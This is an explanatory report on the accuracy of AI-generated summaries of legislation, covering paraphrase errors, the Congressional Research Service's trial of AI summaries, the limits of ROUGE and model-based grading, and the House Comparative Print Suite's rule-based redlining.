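*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich and found that they did worse on negatively phrased questions, such as those asking which statements are incorrect. On questions with 16 options, this was true of every group of models, and the effect was especially strong for reasoning models. The leaders, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, got only about 52 percent of all the 16-option questions right. But the negative was in the exam question, so the models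 may have understood the law and lost track of what they were being asked.

### Definitions and near-synonyms

Paraphrasing is riskiest with words that have a legal definition. Federal laws often define "tribal organization" to include bodies that a tribe's government controls or charters, such as a health board, and "State" to include Washington, DC, and territories such as Puerto Rico. A summary that uses "tribes" and "states" instead could lead a health board in Oklahoma and a health department in Puerto Rico to conclude that they can't apply. Keeping "tribal organizations" and "States" adds only one word and a capital letter, but readers would still need the definitions to know what the terms cover.

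Fan and colleagues list inaccurate paraphrases of statutes as a common error in models' written exam answers, and found that these led to misreadings of the law. They don't report how often this happened. In the sample question they print, the model also has to recall the Swiss statute, whereas a summarizer is given the bill's text, so some of the inaccuracy may come from poor recall instead of poor paraphrasing.

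Supplying the rules doesn't remove the problem, at least for older models. In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and four earlier or smaller models questions about US civil procedure, along with the relevant law. The models sometimes omitted part of the material or applied only part of a rule. In one question, Marla was in Denver for a two-year program and had unsettled plans. Many models concluded that her legal home was still Montana because two years is a limited time. But in law, someone with no definite plan to leave can intend to stay "indefinitely". A summarizer who changed "indefinitely" to "permanently" would make much the same mistake.

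A small change to a defined term can also mislead the next reader. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) gives an example from a news article about an Arizona abortion bill. The article quoted the bill's definition of a "genetic abnormality of the child", which excluded a "severe fetal abnormality" considered incompatible with life. A language model changed the first term to "fetal genetic abnormalities", which kept the exclusion but made the two terms sound more alike. Models that then answered a question from the rewrite misinterpreted what the bill made a crime. This single example shows only that such an error can happen.

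Using several words for one thing creates a different problem. Lawyers usually assume that different words in a legal text mean different things, so a summary that mentions "nonprofits" in one sentence and "charities" in the next could make the grant bill appear to have two sets of eligible groups. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which deals with simplified legal text, treats alternating between "automobile" and "vehicle" for the same term as an error, but accepts using "vehicle" throughout.

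### Cross-references and dates

A cross-reference can determine which of two rules prevails. Suppose section 9 bars grants to any State with an unpaid federal debt. If the grant clause began "Notwithstanding section 9", it would override that bar and a State with such a debt could get a grant, whereas "Subject to section 9" would leave the bar in force. A summary that replaced either phrase with "under section 9" would hide which rule prevails. It could instead use "despite section 9" or "if section 9 allows", which are almost as short.

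The model may not have section 9, or may not identify it as existing law. Plural Policy (2023), a company that sells bill-tracking software, reported that its early AI summaries sometimes confused existing law with the changes a bill proposed. Giving the model only the changed words didn't solve the problem, because a change from $12 to $15 means little without the rest of the minimum-wage law. The company found a combination of models and prompts that worked much better but still made mistakes.

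Dates are easy to leave out of a summary because they often come at the end of a bill. If the grant section takes effect on October 1, 2027, and "expires on September 30, 2030", a summary that describes only "a new grant program" makes a temporary program sound permanent. Adding the six words "from October 2027 to September 2030" fixes this. The expiry date could also have two readings. The Secretary might lose the power to award new grants on that day, or payments under existing grants might stop as well. "Grants end in 2030" favors the second reading, while "the section expires in 2030" allows both.

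A summary can also change a bill's deadline by replacing a relative date with a calendar date. If a bill gives the Secretary 180 days after enactment to publish application rules, the deadline has no calendar date until the bill becomes law. Converting the 180 days to "by next June" requires guessing when the president will sign the bill.

*From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) used a language model to look for problems in Greek legislation. After inspecting the outputs, the researchers thought the model might mistake a delayed effective date for a contradiction between clauses. They also expected it to miss circular references across two documents, because it couldn't process the full chain at once. Both are predictions for experts to check, not confirmed errors.

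### A merged provision in an Arkansas bill

When a summary merges two provisions, it can attach a condition from one to the consequences of the other. Plural Policy published an example in 2023 while showing how AI summaries could help readers. The bill was Arkansas's *Senate Bill 396* (2023), which required social media companies to check users' ages and get a parent's consent before giving a minor an account. According to the AI summary, a company that "knowingly" broke the act's rules would owe damages for harm from a minor's access.

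The bill's damages provision applies to any company "that violates this subchapter" and doesn't contain the word "knowingly". That word comes from a separate sentence just above the provision, about companies that fail to perform a reasonable age check. The summary attached the condition from that sentence to the damages.

Suppose a 15-year-old gets past an age check with a borrowed driver's license and opens an account without a parent's consent. The company has unknowingly broken the rule on minors' accounts. Under the bill's wording, it appears to owe damages for any resulting harm, but under the summary's it doesn't. The bill repeats "knowingly" in its provision on damages for keeping users' identifying information, which suggests that the drafters deliberately left the word out of the damages provision for minors' accounts. A lawyer for the company might still argue that the knowledge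 requirement should cover both sentences, but even if that argument were better, the summary presents a disputed reading as what the bill "specifies".

The error doesn't depend on which version of the bill the model received, because "knowingly" is also missing from the damages provision in the Arkansas General Assembly's amended version of March 27 and in the version of April 4. Both versions changed the provision to let an individual recover a penalty of $2,500 per violation instead of damages, and to limit damages to cases where the minor lacked a parent's or custodian's consent. Even an accurate summary of the bill as introduced on March 9 would therefore have been out of date within three weeks.

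The summary also mentions a duty to use "reasonable age verification methods" but omits the requirement that an outside vendor do the checking. A company that built its own reasonable system would meet the duty as summarized but violate the bill. Plural doesn't name the model, which is now more than three years old, so the case shows how the error works but doesn't establish how often current models make it.

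The summary also omits the bill's exclusion for smaller businesses, though this is harder to call an error. All three versions exclude platforms controlled by a business with less than $100 million in annual revenue. The bill as introduced puts this exclusion in its definitions of both "social media company" and "social media platform", while the two amended versions keep it only in the definition of "social media platform". The summary refers to "social media companies", which is correct for the bill as introduced because its definition of that term already leaves out the smaller companies. But the owner of a small forum who read only the summary would think the bill applied to the forum.

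### Defensible words with a different effect

Invented content is usually easier to catch. If a summary included an invented requirement that States match 20 percent of each grant, a reader could search the grant bill for "20" or "match" and find nothing. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) distinguishes such additions from the loss of informative content, and groups substitution errors separately. A word search wouldn't have exposed the Arkansas error, because "knowingly", "violates" and "damages" are all in the bill.

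Reordering can change the law without adding, dropping or replacing a single word. This sentence uses the same 22 words as the grant clause:

> The Secretary may award grants to nonprofit organizations that serve rural areas, States, and tribal organizations, subject to the availability of appropriations.

The sentence might still list three kinds of recipient, but "States, and tribal organizations" could now be part of what the nonprofits serve, in which case only nonprofits can get grants. The sentence can also no longer mean that tribal organizations must serve rural areas. Reordering is risky when it moves a qualifier or the things it might limit, but not all reordering does harm. Moving "subject to the availability of appropriations" to the front of the original clause, for example, would not change its meaning.

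Translation offers some evidence that rearranging a rule affects how models read it. Chen, Li and colleagues gave models 500 provisions in Chinese and in official English translations. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in each language, but its two analyses of the same provision often differed, matching only 0.38 out of 1 on average. The researchers found that some translations had reordered or compressed lists, and that models then attached exceptions to the nearest clause instead of the right one. A chatbot that answers questions from a summary, without the bill, could make the same mistake.

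Some of these changes may be acceptable if the summary has a modest purpose. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* treats a fact's importance as dependent on the goal of the simplification, and Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements can make complex findings easier to understand. A voter skimming a list of 200 bills doesn't need to know about appropriations, but the same summary may be read by a nonprofit that needs this information to decide whether to hire someone to write its application.

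People with legal expertise can also be reluctant to confirm that a rewording keeps the original meaning. *JUDGEBERT* softened the top of its rating scale because most of its annotators didn't want to declare two legal sentences equivalent. A summarizer with very little space can avoid some of the risk by making fewer claims. "The bill would create a grant program" is three words shorter than the faulty summary and leaves out who qualifies.

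## How AI bill summaries have fared in expert review

Most evidence on how models distort a text comes from medical abstracts, insurance policies and exam questions, but the Congressional Research Service (CRS) has tested models on the bill summaries it writes for Congress.gov. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that CRS had six AI products summarize about 1,000 bills, and less than 3 percent of the summaries met CRS's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. CRS director Karen Donfried described the result to the Committee on House Administration on June 25, 2026.

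CRS has only twelve analysts writing bill summaries, so thousands of bills get one late or not at all, according to *Mix and Match*, an issue of First Branch Forecast, a newsletter about how Congress operates. In March 2024 Robert Newlen, then CRS's interim director, told a House subcommittee that CRS hoped to use AI for summaries "soon" and free its staff for harder analysis. That July, the Committee on House Administration (2024) urged the Library of Congress to make this a priority, but noted that many of the Library's AI experiments weren't yet good enough to use.

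### The age and design of the trial

The six products produced about 3,000 summaries, according to First Branch Forecast. That is an average of three per bill, so not every product summarized every bill, and it is unclear which products summarized which bills. At most about 90 summaries passed. If most of these came from one product, that product's pass rate was much higher than the overall rate. For example, a product that wrote 500 of the summaries and accounted for all 90 passes would have a pass rate of 18 percent. At a 2026 budget hearing, Newlen, by then acting Librarian of Congress, hinted at such differences when he described "some models successful, some not", according to Legis1's *Library of Congress Budget Hearing Spotlights Cybersecurity Gaps, AI Ambitions* (2026).

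The models were probably old by the time Donfried testified. First Branch Forecast reports that her written testimony dates the testing to fiscal 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024). Earlier records fit this date. The Committee on House Administration's *Flash Report* (2023) series mentioned in October 2023 that the Library was experimenting with generated bill summaries, and Newlen said in March 2024 that CRS was exploring five models. Accounts of her spoken testimony are less clear. FedScoop reports that the testing took two years, while First Branch Forecast reports that the products had come out over the last two years. The written testimony is probably the better guide because it names a fiscal year.

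CRS also used the free versions of popular products. Until May 2024, free ChatGPT users got GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than the GPT-4 available to subscribers. If ChatGPT was one of the six products, many of its summaries may have come from a model that was already out of date. A House office therefore can't use the result to judge how often a 2026 chatbot would meet CRS's standards.

First Branch Forecast's other main objection is that CRS hasn't explained how it ran the test. The results depend on the instructions and material the models received. Donfried told the committee that a summary also has to explain how a bill would change the law, which even a capable model often can't do from the bill alone, as with the Harbors Act. If CRS supplied the bills without the laws they amend, some of the failures resulted from the design of the test.

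### What a 3 percent pass rate means

A summary can fail CRS's standards without misstating the law, and that failure would count the same as a legal error. An accurate summary might read, "The bill allows grants, if funded, to States, tribal organizations, and nonprofits that serve rural areas." Adding "long-overdue" before "grants" would make it fail on objectivity, though it would still be correct about who can apply. Adding two paragraphs on the history of rural health care could make it fail on relevance. The summary "The bill gives grants to rural states, tribes and nonprofits" is coherent, relevant and neutral in tone, but it misstates the law.

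The pass rate is therefore only a minimum for the share of summaries that were accurate. Reviewers judged every passing summary accurate, but some accurate summaries may have failed on other standards, and public accounts of the hearing don't include how many did. For example, if summaries met each of the four standards 40 percent of the time, independently of the others, fewer than 3 percent would meet all four, although 40 percent would be accurate. In reality the failures probably overlapped, since a model that misinterprets a bill is also likely to write about it incoherently.

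Passing expert review doesn't guarantee that a summary preserved the law's meaning either. Suppose a bill covers "hospitals and clinics that serve rural areas." A reviewer who thinks "that serve rural areas" limits both hospitals and clinics would probably approve a summary that says so, and neither the summary nor the review would mention that the bill might cover all hospitals.

It would also help to know how often first drafts by CRS's own analysts need no changes. If reviewers send back most drafts by new analysts, a low pass rate for AI drafts is less surprising. A draft with one wrong word and a draft about the wrong program both fail, but an analyst could fix the first in a minute. For an agency with a backlog, the time it takes to produce a publishable summary is a more useful measure than the pass rate. AI could still do poorly on that measure, as the reports about repairing AI-drafted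 bills suggest.

Both sides have a stake in this dispute. CRS was judging a possible substitute for some of its own work and was also asking Congress for money to obtain better models. First Branch Forecast wants CRS to experiment more and share more of its data. CRS could settle much of the dispute by publishing the summaries and the reviewers' scores. Its usual duty of confidentiality does not seem to prevent this, because that duty protects requests from members of Congress and the test used bills.

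At the hearing, Representative Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, said the figure showed that policymakers "can't have a false sense of security" about AI's accuracy. Yet the committee's chairman, Bryan Steil, had praised staff for building their own AI tools, citing one from Representative Keith Self's office that summarizes newly introduced bills, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*. An office that uses such a tool doesn't have to meet CRS's standards.

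### CRS's plans for AI

CRS now wants to use AI for individual steps in producing a summary. In an exchange with Representative Stephanie Bice, published by the Committee on House Administration, Donfried gave the example of a tool that could identify bills about to reach the House or Senate floor, which analysts prioritize. An error at this step would only delay a bill's summary, which is much less harmful than an error in the summary itself.

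In her written testimony, she lists seven such uses and predicts "a significant increase" in the number of summaries that current staff can produce. She says this depends on funding for an AI platform in fiscal 2027, though First Branch Forecast understood her spoken answers to mean that leftover funds might pay for parts of the plan. CRS also wants $1.6 million to hire five data scientists and AI developers.

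First Branch Forecast says AI probably can't fix every cause of delay. CRS sometimes waits for the Government Publishing Office to release a document that is already available from another official source, which can hold up work for hours to weeks. The newsletter also says CRS underuses its Text Analysis Program, which finds similar passages in different bills. When a member reintroduces an old bill, an analyst could start from the earlier summary and focus on what has changed. This would save time but could carry an old mistake into the new summary.

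In fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, CRS and the Library's technology office plan to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Copilot. Running the original 1,000 bills through these products and applying the same standards would show how much has changed since the first trial. Reporting accuracy separately would make the results more useful to House offices that already rely on chatbots.

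### Politico's summaries and the FoRGED Act

CRS found fault with AI summaries before it finished its own trial. In January 2024, Politico announced AI-generated bill summaries for subscribers to Politico Pro, its paid policy service, according to FedScoop's *Congressional Research Service looking at AI for bill summaries*. Two months later, Newlen told the House subcommittee that CRS had checked some examples for accuracy and "they did not pass the test". The transcript, *Legislative Proposals to Support Modernizing the Congressional Research Services* (Committee on House Administration, 2024), doesn't record how many summaries CRS checked or what was wrong with them.

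Newlen's remark is too brief to support an error rate, but it is evidence that experts found inaccuracies in a product sold to people who follow legislation for a living. He was talking specifically about accuracy, whereas the 3 percent figure combines four standards.

Bice responded to Newlen by describing AI as "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that unreliable information produces unreliable results. This explains some chatbot errors, but it fits bill summaries poorly because their main input is the bill, which is the authority on its own wording. For example, the word "knowingly", which the Arkansas summary misplaced, came from the bill itself.

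*The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting*, a George Mason University study, reports a more favorable review. Richard Beutel and Art Nicewick used ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to analyze the FoRGED Act, Senator Roger Wicker's bill to overhaul how the Defense Department buys equipment and services. They asked the models to examine past defense reforms, predict legal challenges, synthesize research and draft notes. A panel of experts, including members of the Senate Armed Services Committee, found that the models often produced helpful summaries and comparisons.

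The panel also criticized the models for writing less persuasively than human drafters and having a weaker grasp of the interests of the groups involved. The models couldn't always explain what information they lacked. The panel recommended asking them questions they are likely to have enough information to answer, and stating clearly what remains unknown. It also worried that staff who rely on AI might favor small adjustments over bold reforms, because the models are good at refining what already exists.

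The George Mason result is compatible with the CRS trial because the George Mason panel considered whether the output would help people working on a bill, while CRS considered whether a summary was fit to publish. An expert on defense purchasing can still get a lot from a summary that contains a mistake because she is likely to notice the mistake, but a member of the public reading the same summary on Congress.gov probably won't. The George Mason study also covered only one bill, and some of the work was policy analysis, such as how the reforms might affect the deterrence of China. A panel could reasonably praise that analysis without checking whether the summary changed a "may" to a "shall".

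### BillSum and word overlap

Expert review is slow, so researchers often score summaries automatically. The best-known collection for testing summaries of American legislation is BillSum, which Anastassia Kornilova and Vlad Eidelman of the legislative tracking software company FiscalNote released in 2019. It contains about 22,000 bills from Congress, with summaries by CRS, and about 1,200 from California, with summaries by the state's Legislative Counsel. Researchers give a model the text of a bill and compare its summary with the human-written one.

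BillSum includes only medium-length bills, from 5,000 to 20,000 characters. This excludes the annual defense bill, which runs to hundreds of pages, and one-line bills like the change to the Harbors Act. BillSum also supplies each bill without the law it amends, although the CRS summary may describe the bill's effect on that law. A model can therefore lose points for omitting information that isn't in the bill.

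The original scoring method was ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words or phrases two summaries share. The simplest version compares single words. If the summaries have *a* and *b* words, and *m* words match, the combined score is

F = 2m / (a + b)

Two summaries with exactly the same words score 1, and two with no words in common score 0. Another version counts matching pairs of neighboring words, so it is more sensitive to word order.

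Suppose a bill bars grants to hospitals that don't serve rural areas, and a CRS analyst summarizes it in 11 words. The table compares that summary with two written by models.

| Summary | Single-word score | Word-pair score | City hospital | Rural hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst: "The bill bars grants to hospitals unless they serve rural areas" | | | Barred | Not barred |
| Model 1: "The bill bars grants to hospitals if they serve rural areas" | 0.91 | 0.80 | Not barred | Barred |
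| Model 2: "A hospital must serve a rural area to qualify for a grant" | 0.26 | 0 | Barred | Not barred |

Model 1 replaced "unless" with "if", which reverses the condition, but its other ten words match the analyst's, so its single-word score is 20/22, or 0.91. Model 2 stated the rule correctly in its own words but shares only "serve", "rural" and "to" with the analyst's summary, so it scores 6/23, or 0.26. Some versions of ROUGE treat "hospital" and "hospitals" as the same word, which would raise Model 2's score to 0.52, still far below Model 1's.

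A high average score can still show that a model usually covers the same topics as CRS. But the calculation gives words such as "unless", "not" and "may" no more weight than "the", even though changing "unless", "not" or "may" can reverse a bill's effect.

Scoring against a human summary also rewards a model for repeating that summary's reading of the bill. Suppose an analyst rewords the grant bill's "hospitals and clinics that serve rural areas" as "hospitals and clinics, provided that both serve rural areas". A model that makes the same choice will score higher than one that repeats the bill's ambiguous phrase. A model that repeats the phrase and warns that city hospitals might also qualify gives the most faithful answer but will score lowest, because most words in the warning won't appear in the analyst's summary.

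Plain errors in a reference summary can also distort a model's score. If a test used the Senate Republican Policy Committee's notice on the First Step Act as its standard, a model would lose points for including the word "violent", which the notice wrongly left out. CRS analysts are probably more careful than people who write party notices, but they also have to summarize sentences that courts later disagree about.

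Donfried told Bice that if Congress pays for the platform, CRS could train a model on legislative data and then return to having AI write summaries. If the data include past CRS summaries, the model would learn the analysts' habits, including how they tend to settle ambiguous clauses. It would probably do well on BillSum, but a high score would be weak evidence that those readings were right.

Old summaries can also inflate the scores of ordinary models. The CRS summaries have been public for years, so a model's training data may include many of them. A high score on BillSum could therefore come partly from memorization, which would not help with a newly introduced bill that has no earlier summary.

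### Scores from another model

Researchers now often have a second language model grade the summaries. They give it the bill, the human summary or both, and ask it to score each summary against a list of criteria. A competent grader would detect that Model 2's summary means the same as the analyst's and that Model 1's means the opposite. This works better than counting words, although graders also make errors.

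A grader that treats the human summary as correct inherits that summary's reading of the bill and will mark down summaries based on a different one. A grader that works from the bill alone has its own default reading. If the grader and the summarizer both default to the reading that hospitals must serve rural areas, the grader will accept a summary that presents this as settled. Instructions to check for other readings and reward summaries that mention them can help.

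Current models score well at summarizing legal documents. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model built by the legal information company Thomson Reuters, compared ten large models and found scores between 82.5 and 90 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.3, slightly below Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model from Google, which scored 89.4. On a separate benchmark of longer legal tasks, Opus scored 86.9 and Gemma only 34.2. Summarizing may be easy enough that a small model does it about as well as a large one. The summary scores may also miss differences that a lawyer would care about.

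These scores can't be compared with CRS's 3 percent to measure progress, because they cover legal documents in general and a score of 88 doesn't mean 88 percent of the summaries were fit to publish. A summary that reverses one condition can still earn most of the available points, but an editor at CRS would have to reject it.

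## How rule-based software shows what a bill changes

Some software shows what a bill changes without summarizing it, which avoids the risk of a misleading summary. The House's Comparative Print Suite shows the exact words a bill would add to or remove from another text. As its developers described it in 2023, it relies on a fixed grammar of drafting phrases instead of a language model, so comparing the same bill with the same law should give the same result every time.

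The Ramseyer rule has required committees to attach redlines to their reports since January 1929. Mador-Haim and Hershowitz (2023) write in *Executing United States Bills into Law* that for a large bill, committee experts spend weeks applying thousands of edits to hundreds of statutes.

The rule covers only committee reports, and many bills change after they leave committee. In its plan for the Congress that began in 2011, the House Rules Committee noted wide agreement that the rule no longer met members' needs, according to the Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Project* (2020), the first of a series of progress reports. In 2017 the House began requiring a public comparison before it could consider any bill that amends a statute. It repealed that requirement in January 2021 but told its officers to keep working toward software that all House staff could use, the Office of the Clerk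 reported that month.

The Suite opened to the whole House in October 2022. Congressional Research Service analysts also use it to publish their bill summaries faster, according to the Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Project* (2022).

### Three comparisons

A legislature needs to compare one version of a bill with another, a bill with current law, and an amendment with the bill it would change. Suppose a bill makes harbor inspections mandatory by changing "may" to "shall" in section 5(b) of the Harbors Act, and a committee then adds a one-year delay. Comparing the two versions of the bill shows only the delay. To see "may" become "shall", a reader has to compare the bill with the Harbors Act.

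A member might propose an amendment that says, "On page 2, line 4, strike 'one year' and insert 'five years'." Few people could tell from this what would be delayed. Comparing the amendment with the bill shows the whole sentence as it would read if the House agreed to the change. According to the Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Suite* (2024), the Suite has offered this comparison since early 2024 for amendments drafted by the House's lawyers.

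All House staff can compare versions of a bill, but they must take a training course to use the tool that compares a bill with current law. More than 400 House staff had access to that tool by July 2026, according to the Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Suite* (2026), and a pilot had extended access to more than 70 Senate staff.

### When provisions move

Microsoft Word's document comparison works well on two versions of a bill when the text stays in the same place. The Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Project* (2021) used it to compare H.R. 2546, a bill about wilderness areas in Colorado, with a similar bill from the previous Congress. Word found the same differences as the Suite, namely a new year in the title and revised descriptions of two maps.

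The Rules Committee later combined H.R. 2546 with five other bills in a document called a Rules Committee Print. The House now commonly starts floor debate from such a print instead of the committee's version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Post-Committee Adjustment in the Modern House*. When the Clerk's staff compared the committee's version with the print, Word marked all of H.R. 2546 as deleted and all six parts of the print as new. The report says Word "over redlines".

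A typical comparison program looks for passages that appear in the same order in both documents and marks everything else as deleted or inserted. Suppose a bill has sections A, B and C, and a new version puts them in the order B, C, A. The program can match B and C, but it marks A as deleted at the top and inserted at the bottom. If someone also changed "may" to "shall" in section A, the reader sees both copies of A entirely in red, and nothing draws attention to the changed word.

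Word's redline of H.R. 2546 was accurate, since deleting the old text and inserting the new text does produce the print. But it couldn't help a member who had read the committee's version see what was different.

The Suite looks for provisions that have moved. In the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021, the Senate changed section 2005, on the Bureau of Indian Education, and moved it to section 11005, near the end of the bill. The Suite matched the two sections and marked the changes within the text.

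The software had more difficulty with renumbered paragraphs. H.R. 2546 listed wilderness areas in paragraphs 23 to 34, and the Rules Committee Print dropped three of them, then reordered and renumbered the other nine. Here is what four of the paragraph numbers referred to in each version.

| Paragraph | Committee's version | Rules Committee Print |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | Bull Gulch, 19,839 acres | Maroon Bells addition, 316 acres |
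| 24 | Castle Peak, 15,987 acres | Redcloud Peak, 38,217 acres |
| 30 | Flat Tops addition, 16,101 acres | Bull Gulch, 14,886 acres |
| 31 | Demaree Canyon, 25,624 acres | Castle Peak, 12,016 acres |

Bull Gulch moved from paragraph 23 to paragraph 30 and lost 4,953 of its 19,839 acres. A comparison by paragraph number would make it look as if the area had shrunk to 316 acres. Matching paragraphs by their wording is also difficult, because they share about three-quarters of their text and differ mainly in names, dates and acreages.

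The Suite's test version of April 2021 marked the differences accurately, but readers couldn't easily tell which three areas had disappeared. They were the Flat Tops addition, Pisgah East and Pisgah West, which together covered 30,305 acres. The developers worried that looser matching would pair unrelated paragraphs in other bills. The current version may handle such lists better.

### From an instruction to an edit

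According to the Clerk's office, comparing a bill with current law is the most complex of the three tasks. The software has to carry out the bill's amendatory instructions to show how the amended law would read.

Drafters often reuse the same words to amend laws, which helps rule-based software interpret bills. *Comparative Print Project*, a set of conference slides by Mador-Haim, Hershowitz and colleagues (2021), describes a collection of 284,094 amendatory phrases from bills of 2005 to 2018. In that collection, 130 words, such as "striking", "inserting" and "paragraph", covered 97.3 percent of them. But those words combine in many ways, and even without quoted text and section numbers, the collection contained 4,910 different phrases.

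An older House tool looked for fixed patterns and could skip words that mattered. The Suite's developers instead wrote a grammar that gives each word a role and a meaning, and rules for combining them. For example, the word "before" has three entries because it can indicate where to insert text, where a provision belongs, or which occurrence of a word to strike.

In the first of five steps, the software searches the bill for phrases such as "is amended" and extracts the instruction around each one. One such instruction removes the word "or" from the end of subparagraph (C) in section 983(f)(8) of title 18 of the U.S. Code. Drafters often make this edit when adding another item to the end of a list.

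Next, the software parses the instruction, which means working out its structure and translating it into formal commands.

| Words in the bill | Command |
|---|---|
| "Section 983(f)(8) of title 18, United States Code" | `select law("united states code"): title("18"): section("983(f)(8)");` |
| "by striking 'or' at the end of subparagraph (C)" | `strike is_end_of([subparagraph("(C)")], search("or"));` |

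The "select" command identifies the law to edit by going from the Code to the title and then to the section. The "strike" command removes "or" only from the end of subparagraph (C), so any other "or" in the section stays.

The software then fetches section 983(f)(8) from a database. This step is complicated because the United States has no single, complete code of federal law. A bill may amend the U.S. Code, the Statutes at Large (the chronological record of what Congress has enacted), or a separate act that drafters keep in their own compilation.

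The database also has to supply the law as of the right date. Congress made Juneteenth a federal holiday in June 2021 by adding a line to the list of holidays in the Code. A comparison run on June 15, two days before the bill became law, would have shown the new line correctly. The Office of the Clerk explained in July 2021 that once the Code was updated, the same comparison would have produced a notice that the software couldn't make the edit properly. The office's developers were adding a way to choose the date of the law used in a comparison.

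Once it has the text, the software makes the edit, here by deleting "or". If "or" isn't there, it reports a failure. It stores the edited section in a separate database branch named after the bill, so current law stays unchanged and another bill can amend the same section. The people who maintain the U.S. Code don't use these stored results to update it, because that work also involves editorial judgment.

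According to the Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Project* (October 2020), the program took 10 seconds to produce a comparison that one committee lawyer had spent about 45 minutes preparing by hand.

### How often the edits succeed

Roll Call's *Confused by Congress bills* (2019) reports that the deputy clerk told a House committee that year that the tool was "about 90 percent there" and that the drafting lawyers using it had to check its accuracy. Mador-Haim and Hershowitz later ran the software on bills from the 117th Congress (January 2021 to January 2023), and it extracted 194,151 instructions.

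| Result | Instructions | Share of all 194,151 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsed | 183,481 | 94.5% | The software translated the instruction into commands |
| Citation not found | 23,976 | 12.35% | It couldn't find the law to edit |
| Execution failed | 21,905 | 11.28% | It found the law, but the text wasn't what the instruction expected |
| Completed | 134,254 | 69.15% | It carried out the edit |

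The paper emphasizes the 94.5 percent figure, but 69.15 percent is more relevant to someone who wants to see the amended law. Nearly 60,000 instructions didn't produce an edit. The Clerk's office uses as an example a 14-page bill with 48 amendatory provisions. At the average rate, about 15 of them would be missing from the comparison. The actual number would vary a lot from bill to bill, because one missing act blocks every edit to that act.

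Most citation failures came from gaps in the database, not from the grammar. The software completed about 84 percent of the parsed instructions whose citations it could find. The paper doesn't explain what happened to 3,346 parsed instructions, or 1.7 percent of the total, that were neither completed nor included in either group of failures.

When the software can't apply an edit, the bill may contain a mistake. If a bill strikes "harbor master" but the law uses "harbormaster", the software can't find the words and notifies the user, who can correct the bill before a vote. The same notice can also appear because the database is out of date, the software doesn't support the instruction, or Congress has already made the edit, so someone still has to find the cause.

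A completed edit can also be wrong. Mador-Haim and Hershowitz don't report comparing the completed edits with edits made by hand. One of their printed examples inserts "deaf or hard of hearing" followed by a comma, but the translation omits the comma. This is probably a misprint, but an edit with a real error of that kind would still count as completed, and a comma can affect which words a qualifier applies to.

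The software can also miss a wrong citation. Suppose an AI-drafted bill is meant to add a sentence to the end of section 5 of the Harbors Act but cites section 6. Section 6 exists and has an end, so the software can apply the amendment without reporting a failure. The redline would show the sentence in the wrong section, where a careful reader could notice the mistake.

Finally, the total of 194,151 leaves out any instruction that the software didn't extract. Reeves and Gullickson (2019), of the Clerk's office, give an example that would be hard to handle, an instruction for the Federal Communications Commission to change its rules "by eliminating any requirements relating to" two kinds of exclusive rights to television programs. The instruction doesn't contain "is amended" or identify any words to strike, so somebody has to decide which requirements relate to those rights.

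These figures may understate how well the Suite works now. The Clerk's reports of September 2024, July and December 2025, and July 2026 all mention improvements to the software that interprets instructions, but none gives a newer success rate.

### When a word appears twice

Some instructions could apply in more than one place. Suppose section 3 of the Harbors Act reads, "The President shall appoint a harbor chief, who shall report to the President each year." A bill amends it by striking "President" and inserting "Secretary". The instruction doesn't specify which "President" to replace, and the choice affects who controls the harbor chief.

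| Word replaced | Who appoints the chief | Who receives the reports |
|---|---|---|
| First "President" only | Secretary | President |
| Second "President" only | President | Secretary |
| Both | Secretary | Secretary |

Mador-Haim and Hershowitz use the striking of "President" to show how the software handles this. Drafters who want to change every occurrence normally add "each place it appears". Without that phrase, the word should occur only once in the text the instruction covers. The software translates the two kinds of instruction differently:

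- With "each place it appears": `strike search("President")#all`
- Without it: `strike search("President")`

Both commands refer to every "President" in the text, but the one without "#all" also makes the software issue a warning or an error if the word occurs more than once.

A person therefore sees the ambiguity. A drafter who sees the warning can ask the bill's sponsor what the change is for, then add "each place it appears" or "the first place it appears". A staffer who sees it the night before a vote may not be able to fix the bill, but can tell the member about the ambiguity. Writing in a summary that the bill "transfers the President's harbor duties to the Secretary" would be ambiguity collapse, because it would present the last reading in the table without mentioning the others.

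Most drafters would probably mean to replace both words, so software that silently did so would often be right. The check is still worth having because it takes the reader little effort and doesn't depend on guessing the sponsor's purpose. It works because drafters follow a convention closely enough that a missing phrase is informative. The paper doesn't report how many warnings appeared or how many users acted on them.

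Similarly, if a bill inserts "annually" into a section without saying where, and the instruction doesn't first strike something, the software reports that the location is missing.

These checks concern where an edit goes, not what the edited law means. If a bill inserted "hospitals and clinics that serve rural areas" at a clearly identified point in a grants law, the software could make the edit without a warning. The redline would be accurate, but the law would still leave open whether a city hospital can get a grant.

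### What a perfect redline leaves out

A bill can change how an existing law works without editing it. Suppose a freestanding section reads, "Notwithstanding section 5(b) of the Harbors Act, the agency may not inspect fishing harbors." Fishing harbors are now exempt from inspection, but a redline of the Harbors Act shows no change because the Act's words are the same. A freestanding section may also set the date when an edit takes effect. The redline could then show "shall" in section 5(b) without showing that the duty starts in five years.

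The Clerk's office recognized this problem in its October 2020 report, which says that freestanding provisions matter as much as edits to current law and that comparisons alone don't give a full understanding of a bill. The Suite therefore includes a Bill Viewer, which displays the entire bill with an outline for finding each section. By April 2021, a demonstration version could also list the terms a bill defines.

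That list helps with definitions inside the bill, but a change to a definition in an older law can affect provisions the bill never mentions. Suppose section 2 of the Harbors Act defines "vessel" as "a ship, barge or ferry", and a bill adds sailboats. Section 7, which the bill doesn't amend, requires the owner of every vessel to carry $1 million in insurance. Sailboat owners would then need that insurance too, but the redline would show only the new word in section 2.

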